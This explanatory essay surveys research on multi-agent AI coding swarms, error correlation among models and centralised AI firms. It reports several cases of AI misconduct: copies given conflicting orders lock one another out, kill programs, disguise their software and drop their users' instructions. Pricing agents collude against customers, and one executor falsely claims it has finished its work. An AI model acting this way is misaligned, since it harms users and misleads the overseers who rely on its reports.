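Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy, which may explain why agents avoided hard tasks. But the agents waited because they all had to use one file, and a team with a lead could have the same problem.

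### Planners and workers

In the next version, a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent called the executor assigned the parts to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to start another round. Each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and the plan could not change when a worker discovered a problem.

Lin therefore dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went along. The executor now had to explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, merge their changes and decide when to stop. It paused at random, did the work itself instead of assigning it, and claimed to have finished when it had not. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs.

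The final design spreads these jobs over many agents. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can create subplanners of its own. Each worker does its task on its own copy of the repository and does not communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it reports its changes, findings and concerns to the planner that requested the task. This repeats the orchestrator design at several levels, so no planner has to read every worker's report.

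In an interview that Willison (2026) published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said the project peaked at about 2,000 agents, with some 300 on each machine. The swarm reached about 1,000 commits an hour and ran for a week without human intervention.

To reach that speed, Lin removed two safeguards. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin let them merge their own. The other was a rule that every commit had to be completely correct. One small error could stop the whole swarm, and many agents would try to fix it at once and overwrite each other's repairs. Without the rule, other agents soon fixed the errors that appeared. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, and suggests that an agent make a final round of repairs before any release.

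Hardware was another limit, because hundreds of agents compiling the browser at the same time overloaded the disks. In a later run, the agents split the browser into self-contained packages. They spent far less time waiting for the compiler, and their throughput rose several times over.

### What outsiders made of the browser

Cursor published the browser, FastRender, in January 2026. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported checking the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. One build attempt produced 34 errors. Lin's design allows for broken commits, but Cursor had not pointed to a repaired version.

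Cursor soon added build instructions, and the browser ran on Willison's computer three days after embedding-shapes' post. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes the pages as legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he would not replace Chrome with the browser (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

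The code itself did worse. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It sells this kind of analysis, but a former Mozilla engineer reached a similar verdict in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He called the code incredibly bloated and said the browsers Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each. Software Improvement Group counted more than three million in FastRender.

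embedding-shapes went on to build a basic browser with a single agent in three days. It has 20,000 lines and displayed Willison's blog with one image missing, according to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. A skilled programmer steered that agent, while Cursor's swarm ran unattended, so the comparison does not settle which method is better. It does show that displaying a simple page takes far less code than the swarm wrote.

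Lin attributes some of the faults to his own instructions. He asked for a browser built from scratch but did not list which existing software the agents could use. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine rather than wait for other agents to finish the project's own.

### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026 Cursor tested a redesigned swarm on a task that the old one had struggled with. Both versions had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Cursor graded their work with a test suite of several million database queries, which it did not tell the agents about.

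After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models it used, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four versions of the new swarm later reached 100%. The difference was largest when every agent ran on the model Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
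| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

Conflicts fell less per commit than in total. The old swarm had about one conflict for every commit. If the new swarm kept up its pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours and had at most one conflict for every two commits. Most of the improvement came from making far fewer commits. With Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, the old one with 64,305 lines of code and the new one with 9,908.

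The old swarm's worst fault was "split-brain design", Lin's term for two planners unknowingly building the same thing in different places. The version of SQLite it built with Grok had three separate SQL packages. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question.

Other planners knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes. They now record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked link to the relevant document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the result is passed through the links to the affected code.

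Cursor also changed how it handles merge conflicts. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July, he had found that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts for them. Unlike the old integrator, it intervenes only when there is a conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it. Workers can also flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.

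Cursor was reporting on its own product. It chose the task and compared the new swarm with its old one, not with a single agent or a team of peers. It also made many changes at once, so the results do not show which of them helped. Lin suspects that review was a major contributor. Some reviewers saw a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the finished code, which helped them catch different errors.

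### What the swarms cost

Cursor also varied the models. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each mix:

| Models | Cost of rebuilding SQLite |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planners, Composer 2.5 workers | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 only | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 planners, Composer 2.5 workers | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 only | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 only | $10,565 |
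| Fable 5 only | $20,057 |

Cursor graded the Opus-only and Fable-only runs informally, so their quality is uncertain. The three cheapest mixes all use Composer 2.5, which is Cursor's own model, or Grok 4.5, which Lin also calls "our" model.

Lin argues that a large project needs an expensive model at only a few moments, mainly when a planner divides the work or settles the design. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while Composer workers with an Opus planner cost $411.

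Most of this gap in total cost came from the difference in token use, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the price of the models. By its counts, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion, which works out at about 72 and 52 cents per million tokens, respectively. A planner can also affect how many tokens its workers use. The Fable 5 planners cost slightly less than the Opus planners, but their workers used several times as many tokens.

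### A compiler without an orchestrator

Cursor's equal agents failed, but a team without an orchestrator succeeded at Anthropic a few months later. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C.

Carlini's agents also locked tasks, but each task had its own lock, so no agent had to wait for access to a common list. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent picked another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes and deleted the lock file, and a new session started with an empty context window.

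The agents chose their own work, usually the next most obvious problem. Working in parallel was easy while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was one very large test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of the selected files with GCC instead. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different faults and could work in parallel again.

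Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop commits from breaking working code. Lin had relaxed a similar rule, but the two decisions are compatible because 16 agents lose less time waiting for tests than hundreds do, and a nearly correct compiler is of little use.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three kinds of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The code it generates runs slowly, it still needed GCC for part of the startup code on one processor type, and Carlini could not fix several of its limitations without breaking something else. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, creator of the compiler system LLVM, was generally impressed by the code.

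Although no agent was in charge, Carlini did some of an orchestrator's work in advance. He wrote the tests that guided the agents and gave some of them fixed jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation. The project shows that peers can build a compiler, but he did not compare them with one agent on the same budget, so it doesn't show whether they are more efficient.

Swarms have since produced software that companies use. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the language Rust. They wrote over a million lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000.

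### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own machine and the same instructions, and they used a shared forum to coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned parts of the code to agents that searched independently.

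With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million.

But the forum group could search more code. The independent agents had to stay within each project's core directories, while the forum agents could look anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside the core. If only flaws in the core count, the forum group's rate falls to about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. That figure understates the group's rate in the core, since it includes tokens spent searching elsewhere. The forum group also ran for much longer.

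The forum group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. That is more than half, although Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they had only those 12 flaws in common. The forum agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but the experiment does not separate that benefit from the effect of being free to choose where to look.

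### Swarms that built a game

When agents search for flaws, one that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's work. For a task with more dependencies, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In one version of the instructions, Anthropic told the agents to form teams. In another, it specified the types of team, such as programmers and play testers. In a third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

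The instructions made little difference. All three versions led to bad games, with confusing screens and events that moved too fast for a human player.

This is weak evidence against hierarchy. If every game is bad, we can't tell which organization is better by comparing their quality. The chief executive also existed only in the instructions, and every agent could still use the same forum and repository. In Cursor's swarm, by contrast, the software separates planners from workers and determines who receives each report.

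The model made a much larger difference. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared version) but left most of them unmerged, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. The same study also examined conformity, hidden information and conflicting goals among agents.

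### Two agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether splitting a program between agents makes the work harder, which case studies cannot show. It used 652 pairs of features to be added to existing programs. The features in each pair were compatible but usually affected the same code. In one condition, a single agent added both features. In the other, two agents on separate machines added one each and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two agents' changes and checked both features with tests the agents had not seen.

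| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

A pair had at least as much computation as a single agent, since each agent could take up to 100 actions. In a version they presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues add that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could complete its own feature alone. Pairs of human programmers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same conditions, while agents solved three out of ten.

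Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs had conflicts 29% of the time when an agent opened with a plan, and 52% of the time otherwise. But many pairs agreed only on which lines each agent would edit. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because the agents never discussed the values their code should use.

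The researchers also examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent clearly explained its plan and its partner ignored it. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives an example in which one agent warned that adding its section to the other's copy would cause a conflict. The other replied that it would add the complete section, and did so.

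In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent adds another feature that has to work, some of this fall is expected even if coordination gets no harder. At the two-agent rate, each feature works about 83% of the time, so all four would work about 47% of the time. The actual figure was much lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

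These models date from 2025, and the game experiment shows that newer ones handle merging better. Better merging alone would not stop agents from making incompatible choices when they edit different lines.

### What the repository, tests and files did

CooperBench's pairs failed where much larger groups succeeded, partly because the paired agents couldn't see each other's changes until the researchers merged them at the end, so they had to rely on promises. Carlini's agents merged after every task, and each new session started from the latest version. They could learn about each other's work from the repository, without any agent having to describe it in a message or remember it. The repository also provided a way to settle competing claims without a lead agent.

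Git can't detect every disagreement between agents. It reports no conflict when two planners build the same component in different files, or when changes to different lines depend on different assumptions. Cursor needed design documents for that reason, and its compiler-checked links made the documents harder for agents to ignore.

In the compiler project, agents could use tests to check their work without relying on any agent's judgment, and the failing tests gave them a list of things to do. An agent without such a list has to decide what the project needs next, which Cursor's equal agents did badly. When agents rebuilt SQLite from a manual, the planners had to produce the list themselves. This may explain why the SQLite project needed planners and the compiler project did not, though the two also used different models and methods of locking.

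Agents can pass their tests and still neglect qualities the tests don't measure, such as speed. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all of its tests but produced slow programs. Lin found that Cursor's agents ignored the browser's speed until he gave them explicit instructions and time limits.

Splitting large files reduced how much agents had to coordinate, because it gave them separate places to work. In the old SQLite swarm, 1,173 agents changed the same file, and messaging could not have kept them all informed about it. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a smaller team that separates its agents' work from the start. A manager sets up a working skeleton of the program, gives each agent its own workspace and puts certain shared files off limits. Each agent has to resolve any conflicts between its changes and the main version.

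Someone still has to find a good way to divide the work, and that division can stop working partway through a project. This happened when Carlini's agents reached Linux, and a person found the new division. In Cursor's swarm, planners and workers divide the work, but Lin has not tested the new swarm without its planners while keeping its other tools. Such a test would show how much of the improvement came from having agents in charge.

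## Whether identical copies coordinate better or fail together

Identical copies working as a team may understand and trust one another, but they may also all make the same mistake at once. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions both possibilities.

### When copies choose alike

Anthropic's August 2026 study gives several examples of copies making the same choice. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program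 that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Such sameness helps when agents need to make the same choice, as when two separated friends pick a place to meet, and hurts when they need to make different ones, as when two drivers look for parking. Copies can be very good at making matching choices. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with identical costs, each trying to maximize its own profit, coordinated successfully at customers' expense. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

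Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests, about 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Constant requests may be a sensible way for one agent to get its job in, but they don't help when every agent sends them. People and mixed groups of programs can also ruin a shared resource this way. Anthropic reports no run with a mix of models, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from the agents being copies.

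Copies in the same situation need something outside themselves to tell them apart. In Carlini's compiler project, Git did this by rejecting second claims on a task. A lead agent can do it by assigning different tasks. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but warns that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different contexts and not all be Claude models.

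Using different models may add less variety than expected. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will score as similar because they share a subject. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, but they also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

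### Facts that only one copy has

Anthropic also tested whether copies can pool what they know. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but other facts, known only to individual agents, should have led the group to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 runs for each model.

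Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could evaluate the evidence, but the decisive facts did not change the group's vote. Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people often fail to mention what only they know, or drop it once a consensus forms. In the company report, the agent that has read about company B's June year-end is in the same position.

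More suspicion would not fix this, because an agent that distrusts unusual reports will do better against a liar but will also be quicker to dismiss the only agent that has the decisive fact. In another experiment, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

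### Copies with conflicting orders

In a third experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut one another out of the machine, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict never ended.

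Even the more capable models did not always start peacefully. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Agents that made peace often removed their hostile code, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Agents can therefore make peace by deciding something that their users should have decided. One agent had also looked for contest criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language.

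These results count against the idea that copies coordinate well simply because they are identical. Copies of Opus 4.6 are as alike as copies of Mythos 5, yet they still treated one another as enemies. The large differences between models, both here and in pooling facts, must therefore come from something other than similarity among the copies. Similarity might still help copies of a capable model make peace, but testing that would require groups of equally capable agents from different companies.

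### How many opinions a group is worth

When agents answer the same question, it matters how often they are wrong together. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation r between two agents' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. If every pair of agents has the same correlation, n agents provide as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

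effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each score has variance σ², the average of n scores with pairwise correlation r has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number.

With r = 0.3, 100 agents count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so adding more agents soon makes almost no difference:

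| Agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The formula applies when agents answer the same questions and someone averages or counts the answers. It also assumes that all pairs of agents are about equally correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked this assumption for nine models with a method that does not need it and got almost the same result (2.16 compared with 2.18).

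Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how often a vote will be right. Three excellent agents that share most of their few errors can beat ten poor ones whose errors are unrelated.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that copies with the same prompt answer any one question independently, but their errors are correlated across many questions because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model gets one yes-or-no question right 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. Adding copies makes a majority vote more likely to be right on the first question and more likely to be wrong on the second.

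The formula does not apply to workers that do different parts of a task. Suppose three workers each have a 10% chance of misreading a company's filings. If their errors are independent, all three parts are right 73% of the time. If they always err together, all three are right 90% of the time, so correlation makes a flawless report more likely. But it also raises the chance that all three parts are wrong from 0.1% to 10%, and when they are wrong in the same way, comparing them does not reveal the error.

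### Measured correlations

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim who compared the five architectures) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

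Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers and subtracted the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance.

Neither study measures the r in the formula, but other researchers have, mostly for models that judge text. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers, and Kohli had nine models judge how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shops. Yu and colleagues drew 32 answers from the same model for each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, and their published results imply the values in the first row.

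| Group | Average r | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked 32 times | about 0.4 to 0.6 | about 2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but using models from different companies clearly does not make their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. For leading models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly equal correlations of 0.40 among the Gemini models and 0.42 between companies.

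Small models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of leading models (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent voters and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves, so adding independence helped less than choosing the best models.

Kohli's nine judges were right 72.0% of the time when they voted, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The gap may overstate the models' shared faults, because an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and a third of the questions were those that people disagreed on most. On those questions, nine models that reject the majority's answer may share a defensible reading.

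### When mixing models helps

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of identical agents with mixed groups, each with 2 to 16 agents, on seven sets of questions. The agents ran on three small open models and either voted or debated. Some groups also gave each agent a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows how many agents each kind of group needed to match 16 identical ones, and the best accuracy it reached at any size.

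| What differs between agents | Agents needed, vote | Agents needed, debate | Best accuracy, vote | Best accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 12 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Adding agents helped little beyond about four when the agents were identical, and beyond about eight in mixed groups. Personas alone added less than a point, while using different models added about six points. Personas became useful once the models also differed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a wider range of approaches.

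Two diverse agents may have matched 16 identical ones partly because the mixed group's stronger models made up for the weakest. The score for identical agents is an average over three groups, each running a different one of the models. For a developer who already knows which model is best, it is more useful to compare the mixed group with copies of that model. The result also comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, answering questions that require no tools.

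Kim and colleagues tested seven teams on web research that had an orchestrator and mixed a stronger and a weaker model. These teams trailed teams using only the stronger model by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Six mixed peer teams came out 2.0 points ahead, well within the margin of error.

Most of these teams combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so they lost ability and gained little variety. One team is more informative because it paired two strong models from different companies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator and GPT-5 as the workers, it scored 17%, about half of what either model scored when teamed with its own copies (37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for GPT-5). This is the best evidence here for the idea that identical copies coordinate better. But it is a single pairing, and a technical mismatch in how the two models exchange messages could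 also explain the low score.

Kim and colleagues also give conflicting baseline scores for a team of only Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, 32% in one place and 43% in another. A mixed team scored 42%, which is higher than the first baseline but lower than the second.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the workers' model under an orchestrator that reasoned before acting. The team scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the orchestrator's planning seems to have limited performance. This test concerns workers' ability more than their variety, but it also suggests that changing the workers does little when planning is the limit.

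The results for votes and orchestrators are compatible. Independent errors are valuable in a vote because the other agents' correct answers can outvote one agent's unusual error. An orchestrator's workers have different assignments, so they never answer the same question, and there is no vote to correct a mistake in the plan. A mixed team under an orchestrator is therefore harmed by any misunderstanding between models without getting the main benefit of mixing them.

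### Who can notice a shared mistake

When agents working separately make the same error, their agreement looks like confirmation. A single agent avoids this problem, though it has no other agent to correct it. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine judges of the same accuracy with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

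A lead agent that runs on the same model as its workers may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models for this reason. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge answers from a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model. The judge marked 71% of the smaller Qwen's answers correct and 67% of the Llama's, although the Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen 41%. Giving the workers different models does not fix a mistake in the lead's instruction.

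Identical peers have the same difficulty, and discussion can make it worse, because agents in debates often abandon a correct answer that no other agent shares. A peer group with different models is more likely to produce an objection, but the group can still vote it down. In a hybrid team that runs on one model, a finding can reach both the lead and the other workers, but none of them is much more likely to recognize its importance.

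Giving agents different instructions adds only a little variety. Yu and colleagues found that different prompt templates reduced correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, but by an average of only 16%. A reduction of that size would lower r from 0.50 to 0.42 and raise the largest possible effective number of agents from 2.0 to 2.4. On their main test, Hossain and colleagues found no measurable difference between judges that shared a prompting style and judges that did not. Assigning fixed roles to copies therefore probably does little to prevent shared blind spots.

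Giving the copies different evidence is more promising, because an agent can learn a fact from a document even if every copy would have guessed wrong without it. But most of the groups that had to pool private facts still chose wrongly, even though their members had different evidence. The team has to recognise which difference in evidence matters, and the copies may all overlook it.

A lead has a practical advantage here, because a developer can give the final check to a different model without changing the workers, whereas a group of identical peers needs several new members before a different answer can win a vote. The mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested had no separate checker, so their poor scores are weak evidence about this arrangement. Judging by the table of correlations, even the best available checker will probably share many of the workers' errors, so the expected benefit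 is modest. For some mistakes, such as mismatched reporting periods, a few lines of ordinary code would be a more independent check than any language model.

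## What the measurements imply for very large AI populations

Some writers expect thousands or millions of copies of an AI system to replace the staff of whole companies and governments. Cursor's browser project peaked at about 2,000 agents, and controlled experiments are smaller. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), for example, uses groups of 8 to 512 agents and gives larger groups larger tasks. Claims about millions of agents are extrapolations, and they depend on which kinds of overhead grow with the population.

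### The argument for central direction

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The argument rests on three premises:

1. A company can copy its best AI into every post for the price of the computing power. Copies of the chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the code.
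2. The copies share a goal. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when employees pursue their own interests at the owner's expense, and Patel expects it to disappear inside the firm.
3. The copies can pass on what they learn almost without loss, because they can exchange a model's internal states as well as words.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) adds that a hierarchy limits the communication needed, since a centre needs only one link to each manager. If all this holds, a huge company could work like a single mind. Patel, who is writing about future systems that can do almost any human job, is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

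*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explains how the copies' goals could stay the same, though it discusses software that imitates individual human brains, not language models. An organization would test one such emulation's loyalty through psychological examinations and staged situations, save its state and make copies. It would delete each copy after a short period of work, before experience could change the copy's values, and start a fresh one from the saved state. Billions of copies could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with identical motives.

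Language models suit this procedure well, because ordinary use does not change their weights and each new session can start from the same point. But an agent's goals also depend on its instructions, and when Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions, the copies sabotaged one another.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies to Shulman that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He adds that an organization loses much of what its copies learn if it keeps resetting them to one saved state. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that knows it all.

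Experiments with language models support Hanson's first point. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximize their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. A shared goal was therefore not enough, but simple remedies helped. Small rewards for sharing improved the results of the models that withheld information, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate.

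Patel also concedes that a firm needs an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss, or its plans may drift from reality. Copies that share a mistake would struggle to provide that measure themselves. The principal-agent problem returns at the top, between AI staff and shareholders, because the staff know far more about the firm.

### The argument for local autonomy

The opposing argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who criticized proposals for a central planning board in 1945. He argued that the person on the spot should decide, because good decisions depend on knowledge of particular times and places, which is scattered among many people. They cannot put all of it into words, and some of it is out of date by the time it reaches the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Herbert Simon's point that no human planner could process all this information even if it arrived.

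Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn the dispute into a model with a head office and two local managers, who might run cafés. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the head office directs all the cafés together, and α the share of that effort's value that the manager can realize alone. Central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager can realize half the value alone, central direction has to make the effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee an advantage. But if the manager's local knowledge is impossible to transfer, local ownership is better in the model.

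Some researchers expect AI to favour centralized decision-making, because it can turn local knowledge into data and process far more of it than a person can. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also bring central knowledge to local decision-makers. For example, a restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, and a local owner who could get that knowledge through AI might no longer need the head office. Easier transfer of knowledge therefore does not by itself determine who should make decisions.

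Acemoglu (2023) raises a different objection in an essay that Khaleej Times published as *Would AI-enabled communism work?* The knowledge Hayek meant "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", which suggests that even an all-powerful language model could not use it.

Both of these arguments for local control are weaker when the workers are AI agents. Everything an agent has read is already in a form that software can copy. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local ownership works better because managers who own their café have more reason to learn about the neighbourhood. An agent has no income to protect. Volume is still a problem, because a centre that can obtain every agent's record still has to find what matters in it.

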